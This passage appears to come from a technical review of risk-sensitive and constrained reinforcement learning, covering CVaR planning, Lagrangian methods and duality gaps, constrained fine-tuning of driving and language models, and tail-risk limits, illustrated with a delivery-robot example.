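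It is unclear which of the three versions of CVaR best describes how people choose. Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to the choices of 792 people in a two-step gambling task. It explained the choices of about 40% of participants better than a risk-neutral model, and many of these people were strongly risk-averse. But all three versions gave equivalent results because the task was too simple to distinguish them.

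### Giving the agent a memory

A planner optimising static CVaR can restore Bellman's principle by adding information about the past to the state. Wang and Chapman trace this idea to a 1977 paper that proposed a "summary space". They describe three steps: choosing an extra variable that summarises the past, combining it with the original state, and proving that an algorithm that uses the combined state solves the original problem.

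For CVaR, the extra variable comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold expression. For a fixed threshold s, the planner can minimise the mean shortfall by working backwards, as long as it tracks how much of s the agent still has to earn. It solves this problem for many values of s and keeps the best result.

In the two-step example with a threshold of 2, the mean shortfall at the second choice is 2 for going right and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 for going left. The planner therefore chooses left, and the threshold expression equals 2 − 0.1 × 1.3 / 0.1 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0, it chooses right, and the expression equals 0. The threshold of 2 gives the higher value, so the plan is to go left. When the agent reaches the second choice, it still has the threshold of 2 in memory, so it goes left as planned.

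The summary can be a maximum instead of a total. For flooding, the relevant harm may be the highest water level during a storm, so Wang and Chapman store the highest level so far. The maximum has the advantage of staying within known bounds, whereas a running total can take a very wide range of values.

Planning with the extra variable can take far longer. In earlier experiments that Wang and Chapman report, they planned for two simulated systems, using exponential utility, which needs no extra variable, and CVaR, which does:

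| System | State variables | Time steps | Processor cores | Exponential utility | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater | 2 | 48 | 30 | 10 minutes | 136 hours |

CVaR took about 12 times as long for the thermostat and about 800 times as long for the stormwater system. Wang and Chapman had not optimized their code for efficiency, so better software could reduce these times. The resulting policy also depends on the starting state and on α, so a city that changes α has to plan again.

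Nested risk avoids this extra computation because it needs only the original state. Wang and Chapman describe a 2021 method that estimated the nested risk of a fixed policy in a system with around 10⁴²⁷ states on a four-core computer, though the size of its approximation error was an open question. Their main reservation is that nested risk is hard to relate to a specific safety requirement. An engineer can explain CVaR as "the average of the worst 5% of storms", but has no similar description for a CVaR of CVaRs.

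### A shortcut that turned out to be wrong

The remaining risk level looks like a more convenient thing to remember than a running total, because it always lies between 0 and 1. Pflug and Pichler had shown how to update it for a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\xi}\; \sum_s p_s\,\xi_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \xi_s}(R \mid s).$$

The ξ_s are the factors by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state, within the same limits as before. In the two-step example, the adversary multiplies the 10% chance of reaching the second choice by 10, so the level there rises from 10% to 100%. At 100%, the agent should maximise the mean, so it should again go left.

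In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning algorithm that fills in a table with the best action for every state and remaining level. They claimed that a single run would give optimal policies for all starting states and all values of α, and many later papers built on the algorithm.

Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the claim is false, with an example that takes only one decision. At α = 50%, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%. In state 2 the return is always 10. With the certain 0, the worst half of episodes average 0. With the gamble, they average

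$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the 2015 method calculates 4.

The 2015 method is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's choice. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. In this example, ζ is also the remaining risk level there. If the agent has already committed to the certain 0, the adversary sets ζ = 1 and the mean return is 0. If the agent sees ζ first, it would switch to the gamble at ζ = 1, for a mean of 40, so the adversary's best choice is ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. In a real episode, the agent cannot see ζ, so it cannot gain by switching.

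A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error. The formula is still correct for a policy whose actions do not depend on the remaining level, and Hau and colleagues suggest this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. Methods that store the running total are unaffected. But Gagne and Dayan used the 2015 method of Chow and colleagues to calculate their first agent's policy, so its path through the gridworld may not be exactly optimal.

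Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value in the table is never lower than the true CVaR of the policy it describes. Any error therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. They also gave a version of the example with a third action in state 1. At α = 50% the third action is best, but the error leads the method to pick the second.

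A similar recursion does work for VaR. To check whether a policy can reach a target return, the planner divides the permitted failures among the next states. If α = 5% and two states are equally likely, it can allow failures in 10% of the episodes that pass through one state and in none that pass through the other. The planner chooses both this division and the actions to make the target as high as possible, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. With CVaR, the order matters because the adversary chooses the division to make the result as low as possible.

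### No single policy for every starting level

A corrected algorithm could not deliver everything the 2015 paper promised. Godbout and Durand proved that in some problems, no policy that sees only the state and the remaining risk level can be optimal for every starting α. Their proof uses the three-action example:

| Starting α | Remaining level in state 1 | Best action there |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | Second |
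| 50% | 50% | Third |
| 75% | 50% | First |

In all three cases the agent sees state 1 and a remaining level of 50%, but it needs to take a different action each time. The proof covers policies that do not randomise, as is standard in this area of research.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. Their result does not rule out using a single model that also takes the starting α as an input, as the risk-conditioned language models did, because such a model can represent a different policy for each α.

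### Limits on a whole episode

A plan can also be inconsistent over time when the objective is the mean and a constraint limits harm. Suppose the limit is one accident per 500 deliveries, or a mean cost of 0.002, and 10% of deliveries pass a school. Driving fast there causes an accident 1% of the time, and driving fast elsewhere is harmless. A robot that always drives fast has a mean cost of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is within the limit. But once the robot reaches the school, its mean cost from that point on is 0.01, five times the limit.

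Moshe Haviv published an example of this kind in 1996 and objected that constrained problems violate Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) replies that the later part of the policy is still optimal, but for a problem with a modified limit. In the robot's case, deliveries elsewhere use none of the permitted risk, so the limit at the school becomes 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02, and driving fast stays within that limit.

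The reply is mathematically sound, but the modified limit can depend on events that did not happen. If fast driving on other routes caused accidents 0.2% of the time, those deliveries would use up 0.0018 of the 0.002 allowed. A robot that kept driving fast on those routes would then have a limit of 0.002 at the school and would have to slow down there, even though nothing about the school had changed.

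With a chance constraint, behaviour can also depend on the harm already done in the same episode. Under the limit "the total cost exceeds 500 in at most 5% of episodes", an agent whose cost has reached 501 can do any amount of further harm without affecting compliance. A designer using this limit should add a separate rule for the agent's behaviour once the cost passes the threshold.

One remedy is to track risk as the episode unfolds. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) limits a risk measure that is consistent over time, derives a formula for the "risk-to-go", and obtains a consistent policy for Haviv's example. It leaves large problems to future work.

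Another option is to judge the safety of each action in each state, but a learning algorithm may then never settle, because changing the policy can make an action that looked safe look unsafe again. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this by testing each action against the constraints from all earlier rounds as well as the current one. In a small example with accurate value estimates in every round, the algorithm then kept the same safe policy from the third round onwards, which it had not done without the earlier constraints. Most learning algorithms begin with poor estimates, so the early constraints need stabilising too.

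## Limiting the expected cost instead

The constrained Markov decision process, from Altman's 1999 book, keeps the mean return as the objective and limits the mean cost. With K kinds of harm, each with its own limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C_k] \le d_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A policy that meets every limit is called feasible. For the delivery robot, C again counts accidents, and the limit is d = 0.004, or four accidents per 1,000 deliveries. Fast has ten per 1,000, so it is infeasible. Steady is feasible with the whole allowance unused, since it has no accidents.

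### Using Fast 40% of the time

The robot can do better than Steady by choosing at random before each delivery, following Fast with probability p and Steady otherwise. Its mean return is then 100 + 8.8p and its accident rate is 0.01p. The highest p the limit allows is 40%, which gives a mean return of 103.52, the highest of any mixture within the limit.

An agent that maximises an ordinary mean never needs to randomise, but limits on expected cost often make randomising worthwhile. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on Altman's results, reports that with n limits there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. The robot needs only one random draw because it has one limit.

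If the probabilities are known, the best policy is also easy to compute. The planner solves for how often the agent takes each action in each state. The mean return and the mean costs are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software handles well. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that limiting the variance instead makes the problem NP-hard.

Some designers cannot accept a robot that chooses at random, because nobody can explain an individual decision afterwards. Without randomising, the best feasible choice is Steady, which gives up the extra 3.52 per delivery. In larger problems, deciding whether any feasible non-randomised policy exists is NP-hard, a result the post credits to Eugene Feinberg.

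The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, finding a round trip that visits each of N towns exactly once on a map of one-way roads. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. If it never randomises, it takes the same road out of a town every time, so it returns home at a fixed interval or not at all. Discounting makes the total reward depend on that interval, so an upper and a lower limit on the reward can force the interval to be exactly N. The agent cannot pass through another town twice before returning home, because it would then be stuck in a loop. A policy that meets both limits without randomising therefore visits each town exactly once before returning home.

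An engineer can often replace the random choice between Fast and Steady with a fixed rule based on a detail of the task, such as the address. If the robot always uses Fast for the same 40% of addresses and Steady for the rest, the mean return and accident rate stay the same, provided the routes are alike. The policy still meets the limit, but all the accidents happen on the way to those 40% of addresses.

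### The price of an accident

Most algorithms turn the limit into a price. They combine the return and the cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = E[R] - \lambda\,\big(E[C] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Here λ is the multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost, and no longer the weight on variance. For the robot, the Lagrangian is 100 + 8.8p − λ(0.01p − 0.004). Switching a delivery from Steady to Fast adds 8.8 to the mean return and 0.01λ to the expected penalty for accidents. These are equal when λ = 880.

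The charge of 880 comes on top of the −1,000 already in the return, so an accident counts as −1,880, the value at which Fast and Steady had equal means in the first section.

The multiplier also measures how much mean return the limit gives up per accident prevented. Relaxing the limit from 0.4% to 0.5% lets the robot use Fast half the time and raises the mean return by 0.88, to 104.4. This gain is the multiplier, 880, times the 0.001 change in the limit. An operator willing to give up 5,000 units of return to prevent one more accident should therefore tighten the limit, because doing so gives up only 880. The multiplier stays at 880 until the limit reaches 1%, where the robot can always use Fast and the multiplier drops to zero.

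### Finding the price by trial and error

A learning agent doesn't know the right price in advance. The usual method, dual descent, repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise the return minus λ times the cost.
2. Run some episodes and calculate the average cost Ĉ.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)}, where η is a step size.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 50,000. With accidents free of charge, the agent learns Fast. A run of 1,000 deliveries has about ten accidents, so the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.006 and λ rises by 50,000 × 0.006 = 300. If accident counts always match their expected values, training continues like this:

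| Round | Multiplier | Policy learned | Accident rate | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 1% | +300 |
| 2 | 300 | Fast | 1% | +300 |
| 3 | 600 | Fast | 1% | +300 |
| 4 | 900 | Steady | 0% | −200 |
| 5 | 700 | Fast | 1% | +300 |
| 6 | 1,000 | Steady | 0% | −200 |
| 7 | 800 | Fast | 1% | +300 |
| 8 | 1,100 | Steady | 0% | −200 |
| 9 | 900 | Steady | 0% | −200 |

The last five rounds then repeat forever. The agent uses Fast in two of every five rounds, so over a full cycle it has the right mixture and an accident rate of exactly 0.4%. But no single round produces the right policy. An engineer who stops after round 7 deploys Fast, which has 2.5 times the permitted accident rate, and one who stops after round 8 deploys Steady.

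A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes. If the designer fixes the penalty by hand, any value below 880 gives all Fast and any value above it gives all Steady. At exactly 880, every mixture scores 100 after the penalty is subtracted, so the agent has no reason to pick 40% over any other share.

### When a penalty can replace a limit

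The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies for each λ. For the robot, it is 108.8 − 0.006λ when λ is below 880 and 100 + 0.004λ above that. Its minimum is 103.52, at λ = 880, which is also the best mean return under the limit.

The dual function is never lower than the best constrained mean, because the Lagrangian of a feasible policy is at least that policy's mean return. The duality gap is the difference between the dual function's minimum and the best constrained mean. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, which is known as Slater's condition.

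Their proof relies on mixing policies. For any limit between a strict one and a loose one, some policy has the matching weighted averages of the costs and returns of the best policies for those two limits. A graph of the best mean return against the limit therefore never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points. At every interior point, a straight line touches such a curve from above, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

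If the robot can't randomise, its best mean return is 100 for any limit below 1% and 108.8 for any limit of 1% or more. At a limit of 0.4%, the minimum of the dual function is still 103.52, so the duality gap is 3.52.

Paternain and colleagues showed that, for a neural network, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They acknowledge that many networks in use cannot imitate arbitrary policies closely, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot that picks its speed this way may be unable to choose "fast" 40% of the time and "slow" otherwise, and may instead choose a medium speed, which carries different risks.

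They tested the theory on a simulated grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer one crosses a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly in each round, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, and with a very coarse policy the agent could not learn the task. This is a mild test, because a limit of 1% leaves little room for randomising.

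A zero gap guarantees that some price gives the right *value*, but an agent trained at that price may not find the right *policy*. The same four researchers showed this two years later. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place, its base. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step solves the problem. But if the agent earns 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step in each region, it does one of the following:

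- With both region rewards below 1, it spends half its time at the base, the most it can.
- With one region reward above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region forever.
- With both equal to 1, it earns the same whatever it does.

Every policy that is optimal under the limit is also optimal under a penalty of the right size. If only one policy is optimal under that penalty, the penalty can fully replace the limit. If several are, as with the robot at a penalty of 880, the designer still has to find one that is also optimal under the limit.

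### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be described as maximising the mean of a summed reward. The robot's limit is a counterexample if the reward may depend only on the original states and actions. For any such reward, some policy that never randomises is optimal, so no such reward can make the 40% mixture the only best policy.

The limitation also applies to tasks without cost limits. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of individual trajectories. They found tasks of each type that no reward of this kind captures, and gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that such rewards can express almost no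 multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks. Risk-sensitive tasks are hard to express because no such reward can reproduce a curved transformation of the return, such as one that counts large losses more than proportionally.

These results apply to rewards defined on the original states. A reward on an enlarged state can express more, and CVaR planners use this by adding the running total to the state. The results also don't show how often the limitation matters in practice. An engineer may lose very little by accepting Steady, or may find that a suitable reward exists but is too complicated to write down.

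### Three kinds of algorithm and their failures

A fixed penalty is the simplest method to implement. The designer guesses a penalty weight, trains the agent, measures the harm, and tries another weight if the harm is too high. This can work well with one limit, but the number of weight combinations to try grows quickly as limits are added.

Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier automatically, as in the three steps above. In practice, they usually alternate small updates to the policy and the multiplier rather than letting the agent finish learning at each multiplier value. This saves time, but the policy lags behind the multiplier. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' region example, the policy switched about 8,000 runs after the multiplier had passed the value at which the policy should have switched. The multiplier kept rising meanwhile, which made the temporary violations larger.

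They describe two ways to get the right behaviour from multipliers that never converge. One is to save every policy produced during training and pick one at random, which reproduces the 40% mixture but takes a lot of storage when each policy is a neural network. The other, which they propose, is to train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input and to keep updating the multiplier after deployment. They proved that this method meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and that the loss in mean reward is at most proportional to the step size. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met their targets.

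The multiplier then depends on the robot's past accidents. If the robot has had more accidents than the limit allows, the multiplier rises and the robot drives more cautiously. After a lucky stretch the multiplier falls, and the robot speeds up although the streets are no safer. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a pedestrian who meets the robot during a fast stretch faces the full 1% accident rate per delivery.

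*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests a different remedy, updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly. Suppose the robot's share of Fast is above 40%. The multiplier soon rises past 880, and the share drifts down. Below 40%, the multiplier falls and the share drifts up. In a simulation with two actions and a best mixture of 50%, the policy settled on that mixture when the multiplier was updated faster, but swung between the extremes when the policy was updated faster. The post finds that nearly all published methods with two speeds update the policy faster. Even in this tiny example the policy settled slowly, and the post cites no complete proof that the method works.

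Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not use a penalty weight that accumulates over rounds. At each update, it estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the mean return and the mean cost, treating both effects as linear. It then takes the small step that most improves the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If no small step keeps the estimated cost within the limit, it takes one that reduces the cost.

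For the robot, both effects are linear in p, so with accurate estimates CPO would raise p to 40% and stop. For a neural network, the linear approximation holds only near the current policy, so a step that looks safe may violate the constraint. Rare accidents also make the cost hard to estimate. At p = 40%, about two thirds of batches of 100 episodes contain no accidents. In those batches the estimated cost is zero, and the update pushes p above 40%. A multiplier is less sensitive to this because it accumulates evidence over many batches, but it also reacts later.

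### Specifying behaviour in a video game

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest evidence against fixed penalties in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained video game characters at Ubisoft. In their smaller test environment, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time.

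They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a character for 3 million steps on every combination:

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, many with good performance |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both with good performance |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three with good performance |

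An experienced engineer, or a search that learns from earlier attempts, would probably do better than a grid search. Still, the largest search used about a billion training steps and found nothing.

Roy and colleagues set limits instead of choosing the weights themselves, and let a Lagrangian method find the weights. Each cost was an indicator, equal to 1 in a time step with the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 meant "at most 1% of the time". This spares the designer a step needed in earlier work with less intuitive costs, where researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn what a reasonable limit might be.

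With one limit at a time, the character learned to reach the goal and behave as required. With five limits together, it learned a trivial behaviour that met them all but failed the task completely. To improve, it would have had to violate some limits for a while, and the penalties discouraged that.

The researchers solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Training was faster still when the multiplier for this requirement also increased the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback at every step. With this change, the character met all the requirements within 10 million steps. In a much larger environment with buildings and uneven ground, another character succeeded under four limits after up to 50 million steps.

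Multipliers can also grow without bound. If no policy meets a limit, or the agent takes a long time to find one that does, the agent keeps exceeding the limit and the multiplier rises in every round. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switching to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, learning had collapsed by the time of the switch. They avoided the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1.

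The constrained method replaced the search over weights but needed fixes of its own. The success requirement is the most revealing fix, because the designer had to set a minimum for the quantity the agent was already supposed to maximise.

### Limits for driving and language models

Developers also use limits when they fine-tune large models, as in Safe RLHF, which the next section covers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds them to GRPO, a popular fine-tuning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then makes outputs with rewards above the mean more likely.

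Subtracting the weighted costs from the reward and then standardising the result interferes with the multipliers. A component's influence then depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its multiplier. If the reward varies ten times as much as a cost, that cost has a tenth of the reward's influence at the same multiplier. Changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation that divides all the other components.

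Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. This makes the weights more predictable, but a multiplier no longer measures how much reward offsets one unit of cost. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

In a 10 × 10 grid with lava and a battery to recharge, they limited the rates of both lava and low battery to 1%. Combining first drove both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, like a robot that always uses Steady. Standardising first let both rates rise towards the limit and gave more consistent results over five training runs.

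A harder test used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of driving scenes, and a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. Three limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The benchmark's overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for a scene with a serious violation. The benchmark's second stage tests whether the car can recover from a bad position.

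| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Score, first stage | Score, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO with limits, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
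| GRPO with limits, standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with limits | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Even with the best fixed weights, reinforcement learning made the model worse, mostly because the car made more progress but drove less safely. Limits improved the first-stage score under every algorithm. The new method's advantage over the older PPO with limits is less clear, since PPO had fewer collisions and a better second-stage score.

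None of the methods met all three limits on the test scenes. The best rate for staying on the drivable area was 92.8%, well short of 99%, and the method with the highest first-stage score still had at-fault collisions in 4.3% of scenes. A limit in training is a target for the algorithm, so quoting it as the finished system's failure rate would be misleading.

The researchers also fine-tuned language models on school mathematics problems, training them to give short answers while limiting wrong answers and bad formatting. With their method, a model with 7 billion parameters got 88.7% of the problems right, using 257 tokens on average. GDPO, a recent method that combines several rewards but sets no limits, gave shorter answers, at 127 tokens, but got only 76.8% right. PPO with limits was slightly more accurate, at 89.1%, and used 328 tokens. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the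 new method was the most accurate of those tested.

### Two policies with a mean cost of 25

Let the robot's cost now be the damage it does during a delivery. One policy scrapes walls and does 25 of damage every time. Another does no damage in 99% of deliveries and 2,500 in the remaining 1%. Both have a mean cost of 25:

$$1 \times 25 = 0.01 \times 2{,}500 = 25.$$

Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so a limit on expected cost allows both if it is at least 25 and excludes both if it is lower. Adjusting the multiplier λ doesn't help either, because the penalty is 25λ for each policy. If the second policy has even a slightly higher mean return, the agent will prefer it whatever the value of λ.

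The agent can also offset disasters by reducing minor damage. Suppose a robot's mean cost per delivery is exactly at the limit, and 25 of it comes from scraping walls. If the robot learns to stop scraping, it can have a crash costing 2,500 in one delivery out of 100 and still meet the limit. An engineer who watches only the average will see no change.

Learning from samples makes the problem worse. Scraping shows up in every batch of 100 deliveries, but the crashes, like Fast's accidents, are missing from about 37% of batches. When they are missing, the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls.

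The 1% limit in the video game has the same weakness. If all episodes are the same length, a character can meet the limit by spending 1% of every episode in lava, or by spending one entire episode in every 100 in lava and avoiding it in the rest.

One remedy is to keep the limit on the mean but change the cost. Squaring the damage of each delivery gives a mean of 625 for the scraping policy and 62,500 for the crashing one, so a limit can separate them. But the square applies to the total for the whole episode, so the planner has to add the running total to the state, and few people can say how many squared units of damage are acceptable. Another option is a chance constraint, which limits how often a delivery causes damage above 1,000 but ignores the size of the crash. A limit on the average damage in the worst 5% of deliveries, the subject of the next section, does account for size. That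 average is 25 for the scraping policy and 500 for the crashing one.

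## Limiting the tail instead of the average

A designer can maximize the mean return while limiting a quantity that depends on rare disasters. Variance, VaR and CVaR can each replace the expected cost in the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot's operator requires the CVaR of the return at α = 5% to be at least 50, so that the worst 5% of deliveries must return at least 50 on average. Steady meets this constraint with a CVaR of 100, but Fast, at −104, does not.

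As with the limit on accidents, the robot does best by choosing at random. If it uses Fast in a fraction q of episodes, accidents make up 0.01q of all episodes, and Steady's returns of 100 fill the rest of the worst 5%:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.01q \times (-1{,}000) + (0.05 - 0.01q) \times 100}{0.05} = 100 - 220q.$$

This holds for q up to about 96%. The floor therefore allows a q of 50/220, or about 23%, which gives a mean return of 102.0 and one accident in 440 deliveries. Other limits lead to other mixtures:

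| Limit | Largest share of Fast | Mean return | Accidents per 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident rate at most 0.4% | 40% | 103.5 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the return at most 50 | 20% | 101.8 | 20 |
| VaR at least 50, α = 5% | 100% | 108.8 | 100 |
| VaR at least 50, α = 0.1% | 10% | 100.9 | 10 |
| CVaR at least 50, α = 5% | 23% | 102.0 | 23 |

Each measure has the same faults as a constraint that it has as an objective. The limit on the standard deviation also rules out a policy that returns 100 or 300 with equal chance, even though that policy never does worse than Steady. The limits on VaR and on the accident rate don't account for how bad an accident is. If an accident returned −1,500 instead of −1,000, the CVaR floor would cut the share of Fast to 16%, but the accident limit would leave it at 40%.

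### Stricter than a chance constraint

A CVaR floor of 50 at the 5% level also guarantees that at most 5% of deliveries return less than 50. CVaR averages the returns at or below VaR, so it can't be higher than VaR. If CVaR is at least 50, VaR is too, and a floor on VaR is the same as a chance constraint.

The reverse does not hold. Fast meets the chance constraint easily, because it returns less than 50 in only 1% of deliveries, but its CVaR is −104.

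A CVaR limit also restricts how often costs far above the limit can occur. Suppose a cost is never negative and its CVaR at the 5% level is at most d. Then the cost can exceed 10d in at most 0.5% of episodes, because a larger share would alone push the average of the worst 5% above d. In general, a CVaR limit at level α allows the cost to exceed k times the limit in at most a fraction α/k of episodes, whereas a chance constraint gives no such bound.

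### Why a price on CVaR can miss the best policy

To train for the floor, we can give CVaR a multiplier λ, as the Lagrangian methods do for expected cost, and maximise E[R] + λ(CVaR − 50), but no value of λ leads the agent to the best feasible policy. With expected cost, the right λ made every mixture of Fast and Steady equally good, whereas with CVaR it makes the mixture we want worse than both. At λ = 0.043, Fast and Steady each score about 102.16, while the 23% mixture scores 102.0. At any other λ, either Fast or Steady scores even higher. The duality gap is therefore 0.16, even though the robot can randomise.

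The zero-gap proof for expected cost relies on the cost of a mixture of policies being the weighted average of their separate costs. The CVaR of a mixture is often worse than the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, because most of the tail comes from the riskier policy. If the robot uses Fast half the time, its CVaR is −10, while the average of the two policies' CVaRs, 100 and −104, is −2.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) avoid this by applying the Lagrange multiplier to Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression with its threshold s held fixed. The resulting quantity, s − E[(s − R)⁺]/α, is an ordinary mean, so mixtures behave as they do for expected cost. With s = 100, the robot's mixtures score 100 − 220q, and with a multiplier of 0.04 they all tie at 102, which closes the gap. The method then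 searches for the best threshold.

The proof assumes that at every threshold in some range around the best one, some policy meets all the limits with room to spare. For the robot, that range runs from 50 to about 102.6. At s = 120, above that range, Steady's returns of 100 all count as shortfalls and its score is −280. Fast scores −104, so no policy reaches the floor and the multiplier grows without bound. Nobody knows the range in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonable guess. They leave open whether duality holds without the condition. The robot example suggests that it does not, since optimising the threshold together with the policy brings back ordinary CVaR and its gap of 0.16.

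"Optimised certainty equivalents" is the name for a family of measures with the form

$$\max_t \big\{\, t + E[g(R - t)] \,\big\},$$

where the function g sets the attitude to risk. Choosing g(u) = u gives the mean, and g(u) = −(−u)⁺/α gives CVaR. The variance penalty has the same form with g(u) = u − λu², which is the identity behind Xia and Yu's planner, though strictly it falls outside the family because this g eventually decreases. One algorithm can therefore handle many kinds of limit, and each round has three steps:

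1. Hold s and λ fixed, and adjust the reward of each time step by subtracting λ/α times the amount by which that step's cost exceeds s. Train a policy on the adjusted reward with any standard algorithm.
2. Run the policy and record the costs.
3. Move s towards the quantile of the costs, and raise λ if the policy breaks the limit or lower it if not.

The limit applies to the cost of single time steps, pooled over time, not to an episode's total cost, so the method does not need a running total. It therefore treats ten bad steps in one episode the same as one bad step in each of ten episodes.

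The convergence guarantee is also limited to reaching a point where small changes to s and λ make little difference, which may be only a local solution. Halving the permitted error can multiply the bound on the number of rounds by 256, and the theory assumes a nearly optimal policy in every round.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with PPO on simulated robots, adding noise to every action so that there was some risk to manage. The table gives averages over the last ten test episodes:

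| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO without a limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Eliminating the cost reduced the reward by nine tenths in Button and increased it in Push. But these four tasks cannot show an advantage for CVaR over the mean, because the cost of a step is either 0 or 1. If a fraction p of steps are unsafe, with p below α, then CVaR is p/α, so a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the mean that is α times as large. The tasks that limited a robot's speed are a better test, since speed varies continuously. In those tasks, the threshold settled at the matching upper quantile of the speeds in 100 test episodes, as it should.

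### From a mean and a variance to a probability

Tangri and Calliess wanted to keep the total cost C of an episode below a limit ℓ in all but 2% of episodes. The direct method is to count violations, but a policy at the limit produces only about two in a batch of 100. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality instead. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any x > 0,

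$$P(C \ge \mu + x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any u ≥ 0, the square (C − μ + u)² is at least (x + u)² whenever C − μ is at least x. The mean of that square is σ² + u², so the probability that C − μ ≥ x is at most (σ² + u²)/(x + u)². Setting u = σ²/x gives the result.

To turn this into a constraint, set x = ℓ − μ and require the right-hand side to be at most α:

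$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1} \;\le\; \ell.$$

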